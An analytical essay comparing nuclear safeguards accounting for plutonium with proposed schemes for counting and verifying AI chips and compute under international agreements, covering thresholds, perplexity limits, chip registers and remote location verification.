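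Better instruments would lower the smallest loss that can be reliably detected, but not to one significant quantity, which is 8 kg. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that the system could not come close to detecting 8 kg even with an error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent. At 0.7 per cent, the reliably detectable loss would still be 184 kg. Reducing it to 8 kg would require an error of about 0.03 per cent.

Small plants do not have this problem. If a plant handles 200 kg of plutonium a year, as ALKEM did, a 1 per cent error is 2 kg, and inspectors can reliably detect a loss of 6.6 kg. But a very large data centre could have the same problem as Rokkasho.

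For a time the IAEA adjusted its target to what accounting could achieve. Through the mid-1980s its goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3 per cent of a plant's annual throughput, whichever was larger. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a plant could meet this goal and still lose well over one significant quantity a year unnoticed. The IAEA dropped the goal when it revised its criteria in 1991. Some people saw this as a stricter standard, but Lyman suspected it also helped conceal how little accounting could detect.

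Lyman campaigned against the civil use of plutonium and co-wrote the 2014 paper with Kuperman, so the two papers are not independent. But the Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that conventional accounting alone could not rule out a loss of 8 kg a year at a large reprocessing plant, and Johnson's figures came from inside the safeguards system. The fourth premise of the case for transfer, that measurement error is small compared with the quantity that matters, is therefore false for an annual balance at the largest nuclear plants. The IAEA has also relied on other measures to safeguard such plants.

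### Three discrepancies

At a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxide, the main problem was plutonium powder collecting in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which operators handled it. The operators noticed this soon after the plant opened in 1988. They worked with the Los Alamos laboratory on an instrument that could measure the plutonium in place, but its readings were uncertain by about 15 per cent. By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg. Fifteen per cent of that is more than 10 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken 8 kg.

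The agency wanted the operator to cut open the glove boxes and measure the plutonium directly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut down the plant and spent $100 million removing the old glove boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, though still more than one significant quantity. The explanation was apparently innocent, but finding the plutonium took more than two years after the problem became public.

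A reprocessing plant at the same site had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan said that since 1977 the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the used fuel, a shortfall of nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium it had processed. Gmelin and colleagues had called this kind of estimate a dead end. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay. That left 59 kg unexplained, or about seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that Japan could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste and metal tubes is very hard to measure.

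The third case was a leak at THORP, a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. In 2004, a pipe feeding one of the tanks used for measuring incoming material began to leak. By the time staff found the leak in April 2005, 83 cubic metres of solution had escaped, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety detectors were not working properly. The first sign of trouble came in March 2005, when the plant's accountants noticed that the measured input did not match what the fuel's senders had declared.

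The accounts did better than the safety equipment at detecting the loss, but they took eight months, and the deadline for separated plutonium was one month. Plutonium still mixed with the rest of the dissolved fuel is harder to use, but eight months would also miss the three-month deadline for that material. Nobody at THORP was falsifying records or trying to hide the loss. Euratom inspectors also had access to the operator's accounts, and Kuperman and colleagues found no sign that the inspectors noticed the loss any earlier.

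### Shorter balances, seals and cameras

One remedy is to balance the account more often. A plant like Rokkasho, running 50 weeks a year, would process about 160 kg of plutonium a week. One per cent of that is 1.6 kg, so the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be 5.3 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. Miller reached the same conclusion for an abrupt diversion. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave no time for production.

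Near-real-time accountancy is meant to avoid the shutdown. Instruments measure the contents of tanks while the plant is running, computer models estimate the contents of equipment that instruments can't measure, and the operator draws up a balance every day or week. The weak point is the error in measuring material still in process. THORP could hold almost 600 kg of plutonium at once. If measurements of that stock at the start and end of the week had independent errors of 1 per cent, or about 6 kg each, the combined error would be about 8.5 kg. Adding the 1.6 kg error from the week's flow barely changes the total, and the smallest loss that could be reliably detected would be about 28 kg. This is far better than 263 kg, but still more than three times the target.

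A slow theft is harder to detect. An operator who takes 160 grams a week will have 8 kg after 50 weeks, but no single weekly balance will show it. Inspectors can add up the weekly MUFs and look for a trend. If the weekly errors of 1.6 kg are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of weeks and is about 11 kg after 50 weeks. If they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, the sum grows in proportion to the number of weeks and reaches 80 kg, as in the annual balance.

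Inspectors can try to remove such systematic errors by recording the plant's normal MUFs during a period when they are sure nobody is taking anything, then looking for departures from this baseline. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a dishonest operator could add and remove material during the trial period to make large swings look normal. The IAEA could compare the results with those of similar plants, but there were very few.

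Experience at THORP was discouraging. In 2001, its operator and Euratom officials described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. But after the leak, the operator said its accounting system was not meant to track material in near real time, and recommended introducing one that did. At Rokkasho, one instrument for measuring plutonium in the process had a total uncertainty of 6 per cent.

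*Data*, a note on Japan's plutonium by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) in Tokyo, reports the Japanese government's argument that seals and surveillance supplement the material balance. If inspectors know every way out of the building and can watch them all, 50 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) is much less alarming. They can also follow transfers between tanks to see whether the plant is running as declared, and they can visit at short notice.

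These measures can make a diversion much harder, but they do not produce a number that can be compared with 8 kg. Cameras are most useful in the fuel store and the product store. Kuperman and colleagues note that many parts of the chemical process have too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras or seals to cover. The inspectors also depend on the operator's help. At Rokkasho they share an analytical laboratory with the operator, and the team that designed the plant's safeguards called full cooperation the most important factor in their success, but a state diverting plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate fully.

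### Items and bulk

Much of this difficulty disappears when the material comes in separate pieces. A fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that goes into a reactor, has a serial number, and an inspector can count assemblies without error. In an area that contains only such items, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. The IAEA applies its statistical tests of MUF only to areas that handle material in bulk, such as solutions and powders.

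In a reprocessing plant, plutonium stops being countable at the dissolver and becomes countable again when the operator seals the finished powder into cans. The measured amount in each can still has some error, but inspectors can rely on the seal and serial number until someone opens the can.

Inspectors do not have to check every item either. Suppose a store has 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a thief who wants 8 kg empties four of them. The number of cans to check at random is approximately

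n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D is the number that the thief has emptied and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will accept. With N = 200, D = 4 and β = 0.05, they need to check 106 cans. If they want to be more certain, they can check more, and if they check all 200 they will certainly find the empty ones. In a bulk process, no number of extra measurements will remove a systematic error.

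The thief could instead take 40 grams from each of the 200 cans. Every can would still be there and nearly full, so counting the cans would not reveal the loss. To find it, inspectors would have to measure the contents to well within 2 per cent, or notice broken seals.

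## Whether compute can be counted like nuclear material

AI chips are more like the cans in a plutonium store than the powder inside them, because each chip is a separate object with a serial number. Two inspectors who count the chips in the same room should get the same total. But most proposed rules concern the computation that chips perform, which is even harder to account for than plutonium powder.

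### Chips last, chip-hours do not

For the chips themselves, the nuclear formula works almost unchanged:

missing chips = (opening stock + deliveries − removals) − closing stock

Every entry is a whole number of chips, so the result should be zero. If inspectors make a mistake, they can recount later, because a missing chip will still be missing.

An account of the work looks different:

unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − chip-hours of declared work − idle chip-hours

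Compute, unlike nuclear material, has no closing stock to measure. Computing time can't be stored, and using it leaves nothing behind in the chip. The plutonium that leaked at THORP was still missing eight months later, when the accountants noticed the discrepancy. But if a data centre's meters fail in March, an inventory in April can show only that the chips are still there, not what they did in March.

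A forbidden training run doesn't remove anything either. Plutonium stolen for a bomb stays missing from the store, whereas a chip used to train a forbidden model can be back serving customers the next morning. The trained model is a file, and taking the chips away afterwards does not destroy it.

The work does leave indirect traces, such as electricity bills, software logs and saved copies of the half-trained model. But an operator can delete or rewrite a log, whereas editing the books doesn't replace missing plutonium. Accounting for compute therefore requires either continuous measurement or records that the operator cannot alter. Baker and colleagues think that counting chip-hours needs no significant research, so the second premise, that compute can be counted, looks sound for the arithmetic alone. It is harder to know whether the count is complete and what the hours were used for.

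The parties could avoid this problem by limiting chips instead of their use. Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement only caps the computing power each party owns, the inspecting body can ask for declarations of ownership and then look for undeclared clusters. It never needs to know what the chips are doing. But such a cap restricts harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

Counting compute also requires someone with the authority to demand a count. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper for the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Several of these tools do not depend on measuring nuclear material. One is a database that automatically collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements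 and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check by hand. Krawec rated an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Krawec gave a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states tell the agency more than they have to, because AI developers already publish some information about their models.

Krawec gave a low rating to the physical inventory listing, a complete list of the material in a plant, because no international body has the power to make companies submit such lists for their hardware. She considered the idea sound. The easy tools are much weaker on their own. A database of news reports might lead inspectors to a suspicious building, but it could not show that 500,000 declared chips did only what their owner said.

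### Compute beside plutonium

Skilled bomb designers need less fissile material than beginners, but not a hundred times less. AI developers can economise more, because better algorithms or data can replace some of the compute. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that frontier AI still required thousands of specialised chips, despite advances such as R1, an unusually efficient reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first premise, that the restricted activity needs a great deal of compute, was therefore true of the most capable models, but it may not stay true of a particular ability.

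Large amounts of compute are harder to hide than plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal take up less than half a litre, so a state could hide them in a suitcase. The 30,000 H100s needed for a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fill a large building and draw around 30 megawatts.

Forbidden use of compute is easier to hide within civil use than forbidden use of nuclear material. Most reactor fuel is low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb. To get bomb material from it, a state needs an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant, so inspectors can concentrate on those. AI chips need no such conversion, because the same chips can serve customers one hour and train a model the next. Inspectors who want to rule out forbidden training therefore have to account for nearly everything a large data centre does.

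The time available for detection can also be very short. Nuclear deadlines are based on how long a state needs to turn diverted material into bomb parts. With compute, the diversion and the misuse happen together, so inspectors have only the length of the run. A monthly account would reveal a three-month run on 30,000 chips well before it finished. But a site with 500,000 H100s could do the same work in about six days, and 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three. Real runs would take somewhat longer, because chips spend more time waiting for each other as their number grows. The inspecting body might still have to draw up its account every few days, while the shortest deadline in nuclear safeguards is a month.

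Compute is therefore harder to account for than plutonium in several respects, but AI inspectors can only choose among the resources that AI developers need. Baker and colleagues compared six of these resources on how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much space they take up. Inspecting a more specific resource intrudes less on unrelated activities, and a bulkier resource is harder to hide.

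| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water for cooling | No | Varies |

Only chips do well on both. Electricity comes closest, since large AI data centres use an unusual amount of power in a small area and often have their own substations. But electricity has almost any use, and an operator can spread out its chips to make their power use less noticeable. Water is less reliable still. Evaporative cooling uses roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres an hour per megawatt, but some data centres use chillers, which need more electricity and hardly any water. These ratings are broad and qualitative, and they show only that chips are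 the best available thing to count.

### What would count as a significant quantity

The IAEA could settle on 8 kg of plutonium because a chain reaction dies out if there is too little material. Compute has no critical mass. A slightly smaller cluster can do the same work if it runs slightly longer, and a model trained with slightly less compute is usually only slightly worse. Baker and colleagues avoid naming a precise amount of compute because doing so could suggest that someone knows of a quantity with special significance.

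However, there is a practical lower limit on the amount of compute that inspectors could track. By their figures, 100 high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy, have the same computing power as 33 H100s. To verify a rule about a few dozen AI chips, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was secretly collecting gaming cards.

Legislators have set compute thresholds at round numbers. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, and California's total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. These laws require developers to take precautions and disclose information, but they do not prohibit training above the thresholds.

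*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty, to be led by the United States and China. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored data centre.

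The proposed ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold. If estimates of the plutonium needed for a bomb varied that much, they might range from 8 kg to 800 kg. The two compute thresholds don't have to match, since one rule requires a report and the other stops the work, but negotiators couldn't determine by experiment which threshold was right.

### Sixteen chips and two thousand years

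One reader of the draft objected that 16 chips was far too low. The largest training runs of the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at half of this peak, 16 of them would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 1,980 years. The reader suggested allowing 64 chips. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would still take about 50 years to match such a run.

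The drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the size of the run. Their treaty bans anything above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times smaller. They also thought the calculation should use a lower numerical precision that developers now train with, at which an H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. With both changes, the calculation becomes

10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 2 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds

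or about two years. With 64 chips it would take six months. For a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, then, 16 chips is not an absurdly low limit.

The limit does little to support the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, at which monitoring is supposed to begin. By the same arithmetic, sixteen chips could complete a run of that size in about a week. A small company could do this unmonitored, and the inspecting body would have to rely on the company's honesty or on other sources of information. The unit also has a weakness, because a threshold in FLOP counts all operations equally even though one at low precision takes half as long as one at the older standard.

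Scher and colleagues set the ban as low as 10²⁴ FLOP because, they argue, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a threshold set too high could have terrible consequences. They also expect algorithms and data to improve before any treaty takes effect, so that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve more than it did when they wrote. Some well-known models of 2025 already exceed the threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, which they put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴.

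This caution makes sense if one shares their view of the danger, but someone who thinks the models of 2025 were fairly safe would conclude from the same figures that the treaty would ban a lot of harmless work.

### Why the threshold moves

The most serious objection to counting compute is that a fixed amount of it buys more every year. Suppose that an ability the parties want to keep out of reach takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After t years it would take

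10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years, close to the limit in the draft treaty. In less than five years it would take about 5 × 10²³, which a hundred gaming cards could do in a year at half their peak speed. Reaching that level would take about seven and a half years if the requirement only halved each year, and a little over two if it fell to a tenth each year. Gaming cards have less memory and slower connections than AI chips, so the real date would probably be later, but the trend is still a problem for any permanent limit. If the plutonium needed for a bomb also fell by a factor of three each year, a bomb that needs 8 kg now would need only about 100 grams in four years.

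Better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, an effect that the research organisation Epoch AI calls software efficiency in its *capabilities index*. Some recent evidence suggests that this effect matters a great deal. If Anthropic's figure of no more than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its frontier models covers every stage of training, those models fall below the threshold for a frontier model under California law.

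Pretraining, the first stage of training, has also produced faster gains recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the pretraining losses OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Loss, for which lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain some of this, and only the part due to better methods would undermine a compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one commentator who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration to efficiency. He also reports a concern that the sudden change is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, though he doubts it.

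Developers can also improve a model without a larger pretraining run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. On Epoch AI's scale, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that the best models' scores have risen by about 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

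Reasoning models also use more compute after training. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and often do better the longer they work. A rule based on the size of training runs does not cover this compute. Such a rule can also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability while its own training run stays well under the threshold.

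Two of these methods, reinforcement learning and long reasoning, use chip-hours, so a data centre's account would include them even if the threshold for training runs did not. Legislators can close part of that gap, as California did by deciding to count later reinforcement learning. Better algorithms and distillation are harder to address because they reduce the chip-hours a developer needs, so the inspecting body could count every hour perfectly and still miss the ability that worried the parties.

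One answer is to lower the threshold regularly, which works until the threshold reaches the level of ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, but they propose to verify those restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, methods that go well beyond counting compute.

Baker and colleagues accept that an agreement probably can't keep a specific capability out of reach indefinitely. They think it should instead oversee models at or near the frontier, so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defences before those abilities spread. Algorithmic progress interferes less with this aim, because better methods also help developers with many chips, and the most capable models should usually still come from the largest users of compute. Counting compute can then give the parties time to prepare, perhaps several years.

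### Limiting perplexity instead

If compute is a poor guide to capability, the parties could try to limit capability more directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. A model reads a text that it did not see in training and gives a probability for each next piece. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

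log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked other laboratories to agree on similar limits, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter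 than people AI can get* (2026).

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on log-perplexity doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. If a better pretraining algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a log-perplexity of 0.70, a limit at 0.70 still applies, but a limit in FLOP becomes twice as loose.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the finished product capable. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, a limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

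Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He fitted a linear regression to 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's score on Epoch AI's scale from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress (range 35 to 75 per cent) did not depend on lower perplexity. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap had forced developers to look for improvements elsewhere.

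A limit on pretraining compute would probably slow progress even less, since developers could still lower the loss by improving their algorithms. A limit on all compute might slow it more, because it would also restrict reinforcement learning. Nobody in these exchanges has made a comparable estimate for a limit on all compute, which is the case that matters most for compute accounting.

Perplexity is also much harder to check from outside. Developers divide text into pieces differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this with a shared set of test data. They worry more about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this crude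 trick, but there are probably subtler ones. Auditors would need to read the training algorithms and examine the data to find them, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits. Their other main concern is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the cap prevented them from using. If the cap ended, or somebody stole the algorithms, progress could suddenly speed up. A cap on compute has a similar problem, since developers would still have the same reason to look for better methods.

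A perplexity limit would therefore track capability more closely than a compute limit, but inspectors would need to see the code and data that compute accounting is supposed to keep private. They would also still need the accounts, because a perplexity figure describes only the model that a developer submits for testing, and a count of chip-hours could show whether the developer had enough unexplained compute to train another.

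## Counting chips from factory to data centre

An account of chip-hours starts with the number of chips, so every later check will miss any chip left off the list. Listing the chips looks manageable under the third premise of the case for transfer, because few factories produce AI chips and most of the chips that matter are used in large data centres. But the premise is much weaker between the factory and the data centre, where a chip can change hands several times.

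### From the lithography machine to the server

An AI chip begins as a pattern that a lithography machine prints on a disc of silicon called a wafer. ASML's machines for the finest patterns are so big and expensive that they can be counted. But they can also print phone processors, so counting them gives only an upper limit on the number of AI chips.

In TSMC's factories, one wafer holds several dozen large AI chips. Some of them don't work, and manufacturers treat the share that works as a commercial secret. An inspector at this stage could count the wafers exactly but would have to estimate the number of usable chips.

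Shipments from the three makers of high-bandwidth memory can be used to check chip counts. If a chip model uses six stacks of memory per chip, a packaging line that received six million stacks should have produced about a million chips, and a much lower count would need explaining.

Packaging joins the processor to its memory. After this step the manufacturer has a finished, tested unit with a serial number, so this is the natural place for the first exact count. TSMC shares this work with specialist packaging firms, so inspectors would have to count at those firms too.

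Counting chips at a chokepoint helps little if nobody knows who the customer is. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, TSMC made over 90 per cent of advanced chips in 2023, yet the Chinese company Huawei obtained about 2 million chips from it through front companies. US rules now require chip factories and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. In November 2026 the government made this presumption harder to overcome when the chip's designer is not on an approved list, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

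The supply chain widens after packaging, because many companies build servers, which may then pass through distributors, resellers and cloud firms in several countries. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). Export officials have no reliable way to learn where chips end up, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

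The third premise therefore holds for making chips but not for selling them. A count at the packaging line would show how many chips exist, but finding out where they are would require a register that tracks each one from there.

### A small ledger

The register would work like the account for sealed cans of plutonium, with one entry per chip giving its serial number, model, owner and location. Whenever a chip changed hands, the sender and the receiver would report the transfer separately, and the inspecting body would compare the two reports.

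Suppose that a company assembling servers delivers to one data centre for a month. Each server contains eight chips.

| | Server assembler | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 | 10,000 |
| Chips received | 2,000 | 1,984 |
| Chips shipped | 2,000 | 0 |
| Faulty chips removed | 10 | 40 |
| Closing stock in the books | 390 | 11,944 |
| Closing stock counted | 390 | 11,944 |

The assembler reported sending 250 servers, but the data centre reported receiving 248, so two servers, with 16 chips in total, disappeared between them. An inspector who visited only one company would find nothing wrong, because each company's own account balances. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep the same number of H100s, 16, outside a monitored site.

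The serial numbers show which two servers are missing. The inspecting body can check the carrier's records and the seals on the crates, and watch for those numbers elsewhere. It cannot tell from the ledger alone whether a thief stole the servers in transit, the assembler never sent them, or the data centre hid them.

The two companies could agree to report 248 servers. The assembler's books would then show 406 chips, but a count would find only 390. To hide the gap, the assembler would need the packaging plant to report sending 16 fewer chips. Each false entry requires another one further up the chain, until someone has to falsify the first count. This is a strong reason to have inspectors, or at least a party with no interest in the fraud, at the packaging line.

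Inspectors don't have to examine every chip to detect a loss. By the sampling formula for plutonium cans, if 30,000 of a site's 500,000 chips were missing, checking about 50 serial numbers at random would reveal at least one missing chip 95 per cent of the time. Detecting a smaller loss takes a larger sample. If 16 of 12,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 2,000 serial numbers to have the same chance of detecting the loss.

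Cameras can cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an option in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. This needs no new technology and could start immediately, but the state has to let inspectors in. The inspectors would see the hardware and the building but would not need to read any code.

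Seals are useful on crates and spare parts but awkward on working servers, because technicians have to open them to replace failed chips. The ledger also needs a separate entry for these failures. An operator could report working chips as broken, much as a nuclear operator could overstate the plutonium in its waste. If 2 per cent of the chips at a site with 500,000 were reported as failed each year, 10,000 would be written off. If those were H100s that still worked, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine months. To prevent this, each failed chip should be kept until an inspector has checked its serial number and seen it destroyed.

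### Chips sold before the register

A ledger also needs an opening stock. Manufacturers had sold millions of AI chips before anyone proposed a register. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million, but that total does not show where each chip is. Sales records can identify the first buyer but not necessarily the current owner.

If the first inventory missed even 1 per cent of 20.2 million chips, about 202,000 would remain outside the register. That is nearly seven times the 30,000 H100s in the earlier example of a three-month run. However, the missing chips would be of various models, and someone would still have to bring them together.

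The gap would shrink as unregistered chips failed, though the remaining chips might be no less dangerous. If a tenth failed each year, about 119,000 of the original 202,000 would be left after five years. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, as in the earlier example, those 119,000 could achieve far more than all 202,000 could at the start.

Scher and Thiergart propose first locating chips, through owners' reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then watching them continuously. They would focus on chips rather than data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow, secret data centres may be difficult to detect, and better distributed training methods will allow many separate sites to work on one model.

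The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further by consolidating the chips. Under its 16-chip limit, an owner with 100 H100s in an office basement would have to move them to a monitored site, sell them or split them up. To find unreported chips, the parties would combine mandatory reporting and supply-chain records with police work, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious places. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored chips, then less access once secure monitoring devices on the chips could replace some visits.

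Consolidating chips into fewer sites would make the inspectors' job much easier. If the 20.2 million chips were all in sites of 10,000, inspectors would have about 2,000 sites to watch, compared with about 40 if each site held 500,000. But owners would have to pay to move their chips, and some governments would probably object if their companies had to keep chips in another country. A smaller agreement could leave the chips where they are and require more inspections.

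### Finding a chip from a distance

Visits are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely. The leading method uses the time a signal takes to travel. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay.

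Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A chip within that distance of Kuala Lumpur cannot be in China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip must be even closer. Using several servers in different places narrows the location further. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 such servers could achieve good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips.

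An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer as long as only that chip can sign the reply. A slow network also delays the reply, so an honest operator's chip may appear to be in the wrong place. A small test in *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post, found frequent false alarms of this kind. Inspectors would have to follow up a failed check before treating it as evidence of smuggling.

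The signature depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could sign answers from somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each chip by small variations in its hardware. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. A state also has far more resources for imitating a chip than an ordinary smuggler does.

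Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles. That is usually enough to identify the country, which is what an export-control officer needs to know, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. A treaty register would therefore still need inspectors to establish which building a chip is in. The remote checks could then show between visits that the chip had not gone far.

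### What exists now

Nvidia already has a tool that does part of this job, an optional service for monitoring the health of a company's chips that it announced in December 2025. Now called Fleet Intelligence, the service runs a small program on each server, lists the chips and checks daily that nobody has tampered with their configuration. The chips sign their measurements, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values.

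On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers could then prove the identity and location of their chips to auditors from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites to check that its products were still there.

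The tool is far from a world register. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a per cent of the 20.2 million, if the two figures count similar chips. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say which models it applies to. According to Nvidia, the signed identity checks work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although the service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s, so this limit is in the service rather than the hardware.

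Nvidia's customers also only need to know that their chips are in a permitted country, but the US government increasingly wants to know who is using them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or helping to train a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

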